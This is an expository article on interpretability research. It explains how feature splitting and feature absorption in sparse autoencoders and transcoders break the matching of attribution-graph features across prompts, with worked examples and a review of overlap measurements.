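# Feature splitting and absorption when matching features across prompts

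## Attribution graphs and the search for circuits that hold across prompts

An attribution graph maps the steps by which a language model arrives at one output for one prompt. Most of its nodes are *features*, learned units that ideally each stand for one recognisable concept, and its edges are estimates of how strongly one node drives another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a neural network performs, use these graphs to look for circuits, which are mechanisms such as "find the state, then find its capital". They would like to find *input-general* circuits, which hold over a whole class of inputs. To do this using graphs of single prompts, they have to recognise the same concept across different graphs. One mechanism can look like several if a concept corresponds to different features on different prompts (*feature splitting*),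 or if a specific feature replaces a general one on some prompts (*feature absorption*).

### Sparse dictionaries and transcoders

A transformer language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to that vector twice, once through attention, which moves information between token positions, and once through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of many neurons that transforms the information at a single position. Neurons are hard to analyze individually because most of them respond to many unrelated things. This is probably because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons.

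A sparse dictionary replaces the neurons with a much larger set of units, few of which are active at once. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for making attribution graphs, give the general form. The dictionary takes in an activation vector $h$ of length $d$ and computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

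Here $z$ has $n$ entries, with $n$ often 32 times $d$ or more, and $f$ is a non-negative function. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, with an activation (the entry's value) and an output direction (the matching column of $W_{dec}$). Training pushes the reconstruction $\tilde{h}'$ towards a target $h'$ while keeping the number of active features low. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

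The two main kinds of dictionary differ in what they are trained to output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs its own input activations, so it breaks down what the model represents at one place. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. As Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) point out in *DifFRACT*, an SAE feature is typically a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to follow one feature's effect on a later one through the MLPs in between. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct path from one feature to the next contains no neurons.

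Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, base their graphs on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

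where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The cross-layer design shortens graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, each activating the next, and the CLT collapsed them into features at layer 1. This is easier to read, though the underlying model may really do the work in several steps, in which case the shorter graph misdescribes it.

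### One graph, from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known attribution graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether it first works out "Texas" or has memorised the completion.

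Swapping the MLPs for a CLT is not accurate enough by itself. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model matched that model's next token on only about half of the test prompts. So for each prompt they build a *local replacement model*. They add the difference between each MLP's true output and the CLT's reconstruction of it back in as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. The result reproduces the original model's output exactly, and the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold.

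Influence then has a precise meaning. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ sums over all the linear paths from the source's output directions to the target's input direction, including those through the frozen attention. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Besides active features, the graph has nodes for the input tokens, for the candidate output tokens and for the reconstruction errors. An error node has outgoing edges and no incoming ones, so wherever a path leads back to an error node, the explanation stops.

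Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to particular positions, although it accounts for the information that moved between them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens following "(b)" but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, adds an account of the attention patterns to the graphs.

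Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. The algorithm takes absolute edge weights, scales them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and adds up the strength of every path from a node to the output. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, those sums are entries of $A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$. Researchers then keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output and, in the graph that remains, the edges responsible for roughly 98%. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Pruning also affects comparisons between prompts, because a feature can be active on two prompts and survive pruning on only one.

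The remaining graph still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers simplify it by hand, reading the features and grouping those with a common role into *supernodes*. For the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues used supernodes such as "capital", "say a capital", "Texas" and "say Austin". The resulting diagram has a two-step route (Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin) and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. It describes the replacement model, so they tested it on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" led to completions that were not capitals.

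Hanna and colleagues repeated the study on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and also found the intermediate Texas step. In their published annotation, the Texas supernode consists of six features, spread from layer 4 to layer 20 and all active at the token "Dallas". In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) obtained 1,182 features for this prompt on the same model, whereas the hand-annotated graph pins 21 features and has five named supernodes. The features in the hand-annotated graph carry only 30% of the influence from the input tokens to the output. Birardi and Paulo also cite an estimate that an experienced reader needs about two hours to work through one prompt, so checking by hand whether a mechanism recurs across prompts is slow.

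### From one prompt to many

The Dallas graph alone does not establish that the model answers other questions about capitals in the same way. One reason is that the local replacement model matches the original only on the input it was built for, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, because its error terms and frozen attention patterns are specific to that input. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, in their section of *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review by researchers from several laboratories, describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but do not directly show how it computes x + y. The case studies are also a selected sample. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their case studies as existence proofs.

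The researchers also made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the same layout, with California in place of Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is decent evidence that the two prompts share a mechanism. But people matched the graphs by hand, supernode by supernode, after reading the features. A claim about hundreds of prompts needs a procedure that does not depend on manual matching.

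One such procedure is to make a graph for each of many prompts and combine them, keeping what recurs. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list merging graphs as future work, and in the *circuit-tracer* paper Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues write that how to combine several circuits into one task mechanism "is still unknown". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different examples of the same task and found that only a small fraction of individual neurons recur. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE features were only slightly more consistent. The model itself may be part of the cause, since a circuit found on one variant of a task often fails on another, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026).

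The other procedure avoids prompts altogether and reads the weights between features. An edge in an attribution graph contains a part that does not depend on the input. For a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues define this *virtual weight* as

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec}^{s,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

which is the match between everything feature $s$ writes before layer $\ell_t$ and the direction that feature $t$ reads. Multiply it by the activation of $s$ and the result is the direct contribution of $s$ to $t$ at the same token position, on any prompt (up to normalisation). In principle a full table of these weights would be a wiring diagram for all inputs at once.

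In practice, Ameisen and colleagues found most of the table hard to interpret, mainly because of interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some nonzero weight. Two features that never fire on the same text can have a large weight between them, but it has no effect on what the model does. Many of the features with the strongest virtual weights to a "say a game name" feature had no clear relation to games. The virtual weights also leave out every path that runs through attention, because the strength of those paths changes with the prompt.

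They tried two repairs. The first was to restrict the table to a narrow domain. Across the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, they kept only features active on at least ten, and most of the remaining connections made sense: features for "say a number ending in 5", for instance, receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. The second repair weights each connection by how often its two ends fire together:

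$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

This removed many of the game feature's unrelated connections, but it also made many extremely small weights prominent. It handles inhibition badly too, because a feature that reliably silences another will seldom fire alongside it. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use the raw weights and rely only on the statistical outliers, but still find connections that do not hold in every context.

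Both repairs make the method depend on the inputs again, through the choice of domain or the co-activation statistics. The weight-based approach therefore looks most promising for closed domains like arithmetic, where a researcher can list every case. Splitting still affects it, because the table has one row per feature and a concept split into five features takes up five rows. For open-ended language, combining graphs is currently more practical, but it requires deciding which nodes in two graphs are the same.

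### Matching by identity

A node in an attribution graph is a feature at a particular token position, and the same feature can appear at different positions in different prompts. "Dallas" is the ninth token of "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" (counting the colon) but the sixth of "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". If matching required the same position, the Dallas feature in the first prompt would not match the same feature in the second. Researchers therefore first merge all the nodes of one feature into a single node.

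Mazur and colleagues, whose work concerns image generators, do this by summing a feature's attributions over positions:

$$\bar{A}_{s \to t} = \sum_p A_{(s,p) \to t}$$

Merging reduces their graphs from a median of about 10,000 nodes to roughly 1,000 and leaves the total attribution unchanged. But positive and negative effects can cancel in the sum. A feature that pushes its target up by 3 at one position and down by 3 at another has a total of 0, the same as a feature with no effect. Merging can also combine nodes that play different roles. In the Gemma annotation of the Dallas prompt, one layer-20 feature appears at both "Dallas" and the final "is", but only the node at "Dallas" belongs to the Texas supernode.

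With positions gone, the simplest rule is *matching by identity*: two nodes match only if they are the same feature of the same dictionary, with the same layer and index. An edge matches if both of its ends do. The usual score for two graphs is their Jaccard overlap, the number of features they share divided by the number found in either. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use this kind of comparison to sort the inputs that activate one chosen feature. For each input, they collect the earlier features and attention heads that contribute strongly, discard any that contribute on too few inputs, and cluster the inputs by Jaccard overlap. The rule is easy to compute and needs no human judgement, but it ignores similarity between features, so it treats two features with nearly the same meaning like any other pair of different features.

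Feature splitting makes that strictness a problem. Splitting occurs when several features represent one concept, each active in only some of the concept's contexts. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described it in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), after training dictionaries of different sizes on the same small model and seeing single features in a smaller dictionary split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and these subsets appeared to get narrower as the CLT got larger.

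Feature absorption happens when a general feature fails to fire on some inputs where it should, because a more specific feature carries its content there. David Chanin and colleagues named it in *A is for Absorption* (2024), a study of features for the first letter of a word, and traced it to the pressure in training to keep few features active. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a feature for US cities that fires for every city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. The general feature would appear in the graph for a prompt about Dallas but not in the graph for the same question about Los Angeles, even if the model used the idea of a US city in the same way for both prompts.

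## How splitting and absorption break matching by feature identity

Matching by identity works only if a dictionary uses the same feature for a concept on every prompt, but training doesn't require this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. For some very common kinds of concept, a dictionary does this best by using different features on different inputs.

### Why sparsity favours absorption

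Suppose a model represents the parent concept "starts with S" and the child concept "the word is *short*" by orthogonal unit vectors $u$ and $v$ in its activation space. The child never occurs without the parent, because "short" always starts with S. On 20% of inputs the parent occurs alone and the activation is $u$. On 5% both occur and the activation is $u + v$. On the other 75% neither occurs.

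The obvious dictionary has one feature for each concept. On average it uses

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$$

active features per input. Now change two things. Let the child feature write $u + v$ instead of $v$, and let the parent feature read $u - v$ instead of $u$. When both concepts occur, the parent feature's input is $1 - 1 = 0$, so it stays silent, and the child feature produces $u + v$ by itself. The reconstruction is exact in every case, as before, but the average is now

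$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.25$$

Any pressure towards fewer active features favours the second dictionary. Its parent feature now stands for "starts with S, unless the word is *short*".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove a more general version. They let the parent feature read $u - \delta v$ and the child feature write $v + \delta u$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and the expected total activation is

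$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone. This falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, so gradient descent has a downhill path all the way to full absorption. The proof puts no price on the length of the child's output direction, which grows from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$. That turns out not to matter much. If every output direction must have length 1, the child feature has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$, and the total comes to about 0.27, which is still below 0.30.

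The argument also applies to transcoders, which are trained with the same kind of penalty. To compute it for their cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each feature's activation by the length of its output vectors and pass the product through a tanh function. Because tanh levels off, every strongly active feature adds about the same amount to the penalty, so using one such feature in place of two cuts their contribution nearly in half.

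Chanin and colleagues also trained a small SAE on artificial data with these probabilities. It recovered all the concepts when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbing solution when the child occurred only with the parent. Sometimes the parent feature still fired weakly alongside the child, which they call partial absorption. When the strength of the parent concept varied, the parent feature fired at 0.22 alongside the child, compared with 1.00 on its own, and it switched off once the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when the child sometimes occurred without the parent. An SAE that directly limits the number of active features, without penalizing the size of their activations, showed absorption too.

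*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" in a different sense, to mean that a dictionary has a shared direction for a family such as fruit but no separate features for apple, banana and pear. This would make matching easier, since every fruit prompt would have the same node. Here, absorption always means that the parent feature fails to fire on some inputs it should cover.

### Why wider dictionaries split concepts

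The same arithmetic can produce splitting. Suppose a concept occurs on 25% of inputs, always in one of five equally common contexts, and each context has its own direction. With one general feature and five context features, two features are active whenever the concept occurs, an average of 0.50 per input. If five features instead each write the concept together with one context, only one is active whenever the concept occurs, an average of 0.25. The parent feature is then replaced by five *fragments*, each active in one of the five contexts.

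A small dictionary has too few features to use five on one concept. It does better with a single feature for what the contexts have in common, leaving the differences between them as reconstruction error. A wider dictionary has more features available, and training can lower the error by assigning them to the most common contexts first, so concepts that have a single feature in a small dictionary tend to have several in a large one.

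Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of splitting in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, where one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". To detect such splits, they train a classifier on the single best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, and track its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall). In a typical split, the score rises by about 0.08 when the second feature is added and by less than 0.01 with each feature after that. Both features are easy to recognise, so they do not consider this kind of split a problem in itself, but it is a problem for matching by identity because a prompt about London and a prompt about lemons would have no "starts with L" feature in common.

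Splitting also happens in transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows a single neuron in Gemma 3 4B, another open model from Google, with two transcoder features that align with it equally strongly. This example is useful because the model itself has one unit where the dictionary has two. The usual quality scores may not reveal splitting. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an SAE can do well on these scores while splitting one feature of the network into several.

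### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a spelling task. After a few worked examples, the prompt ends with "dog has the first letter:", and the model should answer "D". For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations at a word to predict whether the word starts with that letter. They compared the probes with features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. None of these SAEs had features that identified first letters as well as the probes did.

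For example, in one layer-3 SAE, feature 6510 looks like a "starts with S" feature and has an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on the word "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its output direction is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" probe as feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for "S" far more than zeroing any other feature did. After the researchers removed the part of feature 1085 that lies along the probe direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

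Their general test works the same way. For each letter, they find the main feature and any fragments, then collect the words where none of these features is active but the probe answers correctly. For each of these words, they estimate every active feature's effect on the model's answer. A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect points at least slightly along the probe direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next largest. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe gets right.

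They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained themselves for two other small models, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a blog post by kubadvorak, gives rates for the 16,000-feature SAEs at layer 12 of the same model. The mean is 3.2%, and the rates range from 12.7% in an SAE with 22 active features per token to 1.0% in one with 445.

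The test is conservative because it misses cases where two features absorb the concept together or where the parent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, and changing anything at the word has little effect. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that a later version by Karvonen and colleagues avoids this limit by measuring how much each feature contributes along the probe direction instead of removing features.

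A low absorption rate doesn't guarantee that the parent feature is present, either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applied the probe criterion to SAEs of three widths and found a rate of at most 7.8% for those with standard ReLU activations. But in the sparsest of these, with fewer than about 50 active features, the features chosen for a letter fired on only 9–70% of its words, and no other feature replaced them on the rest. The absorption rate does not count these gaps, but a missing node causes the same matching problem whether or not another feature has replaced it.

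All these rates come from SAEs, mostly from 2024, and cover one narrow kind of concept. Researchers have since proposed training methods meant to reduce absorption. The rates are therefore only a guide to how often a parent feature might be missing from an attribution graph, which would be built on transcoders.

### Pooling a split concept over twelve prompts

Merging graphs requires a rule for which features to keep. The simplest is the intersection, which keeps features that appear in every graph. A presence threshold is more lenient and keeps features that appear in, say, at least half of them. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) uses a graded rule. Its main method edits one fact in a model (for example, moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome) and finds the features whose role in the attribution graph changes. It also provides a tool that pools these results over several phrasings of the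 same fact to reduce the noise of relying on one prompt.

The tool first adds up a feature's scores over all token positions in prompt $p$ and divides by the prompt's median, which gives $\Phi_i(p)$ for feature $i$. It discards features that the edit strengthens on some prompts and weakens on others. For the rest, it takes a power mean over the $m$ prompts:

$$\mathrm{MPD}_i = \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

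Setting $\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives a "breadth" score, which favours features that recur across phrasings, while $\rho = 2$ gives a "peak" score, which favours features that matter a lot on at least one phrasing. Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it, but we can work out its effect on a split concept from the formula.

Suppose twelve prompts ask for the capital of a country, with countries from four continents and three phrasings of the question, and on every prompt a "country" concept in the model drives a "say a capital" concept. If the dictionary had one "country" feature that scored 1 on every prompt, that feature's breadth and peak would both be 1. If the dictionary instead split "country" by continent, each of the four resulting features would score 1 on three prompts and 0 on the other nine.

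The intersection is empty. The 50% threshold also drops every fragment, since each appears on only 25% of the prompts. For the power means,

$$\text{breadth} = \Big(\frac{3 \times \sqrt{1}}{12}\Big)^2 = 0.0625, \qquad \text{peak} = \sqrt{\frac{3 \times 1^2}{12}} = 0.5$$

In general, an even split into $k$ fragments divides breadth by $k^2$ and peak by $\sqrt{k}$. A fragment's breadth of 0.0625 is lower than that of a feature that scores only 0.1 on all twelve prompts, such as one that responds to the question format. The breadth ranking therefore places a weak and probably uninteresting feature above every fragment of the important concept. The peak score penalizes fragments less, but it also favors features that may matter only by accident. A feature that scores 2 on a single prompt and 0 on the others has a peak score of 0.58, which is higher than that of any fragment.

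Lowering the presence threshold to 25% would keep the fragments in this example, but it would also keep every other feature that appears on three prompts. A concept split into six would still be missed, and a researcher doesn't know in advance how many pieces to expect.

Splitting makes edges even harder to match than features. Suppose the dictionary has also split "say a capital", but by phrasing, into three fragments that each appear on four prompts. Every combination of continent and phrasing occurs once, so the single connection from "country" to "say a capital" becomes twelve different edges, each seen on one prompt.

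| | Unsplit concept | One of four "country" fragments | One of twelve edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where it appears | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Intersection | kept | lost | lost |
| 50% threshold | kept | lost | lost |
| Breadth | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.007 |
| Peak | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

The twelve prompts form 66 pairs. Only 12 of those pairs share a "country" feature, and none shares an edge. The model would seem to use a different mechanism for every question if we compared prompts by the Jaccard overlap of their edges. How many edges match depends on whether the two concepts are split in the same way. If the dictionary had divided both by continent, there would be four edges, each appearing in three prompts, and the edges would be no harder to find than the nodes.

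This is close to a worst case, with clean fragments and evenly mixed prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) found feature overlap well above chance between real graphs for reworded prompts, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a stable core of features across prompts. But a core found by matching feature identity can contain only concepts that the dictionary represents mostly with a single feature.

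If the four "country" fragments are added within each prompt before pooling, the total is 1 on every prompt, and both scores return to 1. Adding the four breadth scores after pooling gives only 0.25. So the grouping has to come before the pooling, and it requires knowing which four features belong together.

### How absorption moves an influence to another feature

Absorption causes a different problem, because the parent feature usually survives pooling. Suppose that in the graphs for two spelling prompts, one about "snake" and one about "short", a later feature, "say S", reads the direction $u$ with weight $w$ and is unaffected by $v$. On "snake", the "starts with S" feature fires at 1, so its edge to "say S" has weight $1 \times w = w$. On "short", that feature does not fire, so its node is missing from the graph. The "short" feature fires at 1 and writes $u + v$, so its edge to "say S"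 also has weight $w$. The influence on "say S" is the same in both graphs, but it is assigned to a different feature in each.

Absorption also changes the incoming edges. In the absorbing solution, the "short" feature reads only $v$. If an earlier feature computed the first letter and wrote $u$, it would have an edge to "starts with S" on the "snake" prompt but no edge to the "short" feature on the "short" prompt. The graph for the "short" prompt also doesn't show why the parent feature, "starts with S", is inactive. Its inputs from $u$ and $v$ cancel, but by default the graphs contain only active features, so there is no node where a reader could see the cancellation.

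Someone who reads the "short" graph on its own would see a word feature pushing directly towards "S". They would naturally infer that the model has memorised the spelling of "short" and uses a general letter concept for "snake". Some model could work this way, and its graph would look much the same.

Over many prompts, the consequences depend on the pooling rule. If the parent is present on eleven prompts of twelve, it passes a 50% threshold easily and has a breadth of 0.84. The "short" feature appears only once, so the threshold drops it. The merged circuit is then correct for eleven words but lacks the "short" feature it needs for the twelfth. The intersection is much more fragile, because one exception removes the parent. If exceptions fall at random, the parent would remain in an intersection of twelve graphs about two times in three at the 3.2% mean absorption rate from the layer-12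 SAEs, and one time in five at the 12.7% rate of the sparsest SAE.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats absorption in roughly the same way, as a test of whether the same units represent a concept across inputs. Partial absorption is harder to notice because the parent feature stays active. If it fires at 0.22 instead of 1.00, all its outgoing edges shrink to 22% of their usual size, and pruning may then remove it.

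### Why a union of the graphs is not enough

Taking the union of the graphs keeps every node and edge but loses the information about which nodes appeared together. For the twelve questions about capitals, the union has all four "country" fragments, all three "say a capital" fragments and all twelve edges. Each "say a capital" fragment has four inputs, which looks like a mechanism that combines four sources, but only one of the four is active on any actual prompt.

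Restoring that information helps only a little, because two features that never appear together might be fragments of one concept or might be unrelated, and most pairs of features in a large dictionary rarely fire together. We also can't tell from the union whether a concept was split or the model really handles the cases differently. If the model had four separate mechanisms for countries on different continents, the union could have the same nodes and edges. With absorption, the union has edges from both "starts with S" and "short" to "say S", which looks like a general rule plus a memorised exception.

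Within one graph, researchers can fix some of this by hand. When the 18-layer research model completed an acronym for a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on "Digital", each responding to different cases and contexts of the word. All three pushed towards the same later features, so the researchers grouped them into one supernode. They add that this approach makes it hard to study how a mechanism generalises, because different subsets of a group may be active on different prompts. A supernode made from one graph leaves out any related features that were inactive on that prompt.

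Fragments of a concept that fire together also look unimportant when tested one at a time. Friedman and Song changed individual features in Gemma-2-2B and found that changing one alone rarely shifts the model's output, which they attribute to concepts being split across several features. Testing each node of the union separately would therefore tend to underestimate the importance of the concepts that the dictionary splits most.

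### Other reasons a node can be missing

A feature can be absent from a graph for reasons unrelated to splitting or absorption, the most common of which is probably pruning. Many tools also limit the size of the graph before pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* considers only the 7,500 most influential features on each prompt. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps the top 4,096 and then prunes to the smallest graph with 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence. These cut-offs are relative to the other features on the same prompt, so a feature is more likely to be excluded on a prompt where more features have a strong influence. Edges are more likely to be removed than nodes. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically leaves only about one edge in 500. Checking the feature's activation before pruning shows whether it fired at all.

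Reconstruction error is another cause of failed matches. If the dictionary reconstructs a prompt's activations poorly, a concept the model represents may end up in an error node. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme example, a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the model's refusal came from. A plainly worded version of the request might well have a readable graph, and the two graphs would then have little in common even if the model refused both requests for the same reason. Comparing the share of influence from error nodes on each prompt gives some idea of how much those nodes could be hiding.

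Comparing features at only one token position can also cause mismatches, even after merging. In the spelling task, the letter is present at the word in early layers, and attention moves it to the end of the prompt around layer 18. A researcher who collected features only at the word would find nothing useful about the letter in later layers, and one who collected them only at the end would miss the earlier features.

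## How much the features differ from prompt to prompt

Several research groups have measured how often the same features recur on related prompts. Their figures vary widely, partly because the groups changed different parts of the prompts. In one study, only the model's answer stayed the same from prompt to prompt, while in others only a name or a single word changed. To interpret an overlap figure, we need to know how many features should have changed anyway.

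### Features that cover only part of a concept

Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve prompts in their "during" test, and the features seemed to get less general as the CLT got larger. Their CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku had between 300,000 and 30 million features. The test results are the most direct sign that features can be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind.

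The result comes from activations rather than pruned graphs, so pruning can't explain it. The comparison between CLTs of different sizes is especially useful because the model stays the same. If Haiku had several separate mechanisms for saying "during", that could explain narrow features in any one CLT, but not why the features get narrower in a larger one. At least some of the narrowness must therefore come from the CLT.

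The test used only twelve prompts, though, and a feature had to be active on all of them to pass, so one active on eleven would fail. Ameisen and colleagues don't report how many prompts the broadest feature was active on. They point out that each feature may represent something sensible, such as one kind of context that calls for "during". The features would then be accurate but too specific for the question. A smaller CLT might help, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

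*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how narrow a feature can be on a task that researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, tends to continue with a later year. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had traced this behaviour to MLP neurons that together suppress earlier years and promote later ones. The Goodfire researchers trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and made an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. They then tested the most influential features on about 100 prompts that differed only in the starting year.

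Feature 461858 contributed to the output only for starting years from 06 to 14, and feature 349410 only for 11. Feature 425104 promoted late years largely regardless of the starting year. Graphs for 1711 and 1750 could therefore have feature 425104 in common but not the other two. The researchers suspect that there are many similar narrow features for other starting years, but they didn't look for them. Because they chose features from the 1711 graph, they were more likely to find ones tuned to 11.

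These features may not all be fragments of one "greater than" concept. Goodfire measures the contribution of feature $f$ to a candidate year $t$ as

$$\mathrm{attr}(f,t) = a_f \Big\langle \sum_i W_{dec}^{f,i},\; u_t \Big\rangle$$

where the sum runs over the layers that the feature writes to and $u_t$ is the direction that raises the model's score for year $t$. Only the activation $a_f$ depends on the starting year. A feature therefore always promotes and suppresses the same years, and only the strength of its effect changes. To move the cut-off from 11 to 50, the model has to activate different features or change their relative strengths. Some variation between graphs is thus part of a correct account of the task, and the same argument applies to individual neurons. It is less clear that the task needs a feature for 11 alone. In ordinary text, feature 349410 fires before many numbers under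 30, so it is less specific than it looks here.

### The same sentence about different things

Birardi and Paulo provide the most extensive figures for real attribution graphs in the 2026 version of their paper. They used Gemma-2-2B and a public CLT, with factual questions about US states (such as the one about Dallas), books, products and paintings. Their Jaccard figures look low partly because the score counts every unmatched feature in both graphs. If two graphs have $n$ features each and share $s$ of them, then

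$$J = \frac{s}{2n - s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{s}{n} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

The table includes this shared fraction, which is exact only for graphs of equal size.

| Domain | Pairs of graphs | Jaccard, all layers | Shared fraction | Jaccard, early layers | Jaccard, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 1,225 | 0.465 | 63% | 0.543 | 0.293 |
| Books | 210 | 0.308 | 47% | 0.347 | 0.184 |
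| Products | 91 | 0.364 | 53% | 0.496 | 0.164 |
| Paintings | 66 | 0.286 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.212 |

These figures almost certainly compare graphs about different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland. Birardi and Paulo present them as a test of rewording, with five differently worded prompts for each entity that all call for the same answer. But comparing five wordings would give ten pairs per state, or 500 for the fifty states. The reported count is 1,225, which is the number of pairs among fifty states (50 × 49 / 2). The other three counts are the numbers of pairs among 21, 14 and 12 entities, which makes 97 entities in all, the same total they report.

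A graph about Dallas should contain features for Texas and Austin that a graph about Oakland lacks, so perfect overlap would be a bad sign. But the features that fire on the words "The capital of the state containing" must be the same in both prompts, however the dictionary has split its concepts. Those words come before the city, and a language model processes text from left to right, so their activations are identical. Only pruning can make the two graphs differ at those positions. The overlap figures combine these positions with the city and the positions after it, where the features may differ.

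The fall in overlap from early to late layers is also hard to interpret. Early layers overlap 1.4 to 3.0 times as much as late ones. Birardi and Paulo take this to mean that early layers contain general machinery and late layers contain features for particular entities. That is plausible, since the late layers have to produce a different answer for each prompt. However, late layers also contain many "say X" features, and the "during" test suggests that dictionaries split this kind of feature, which would also lower the late-layer overlap.

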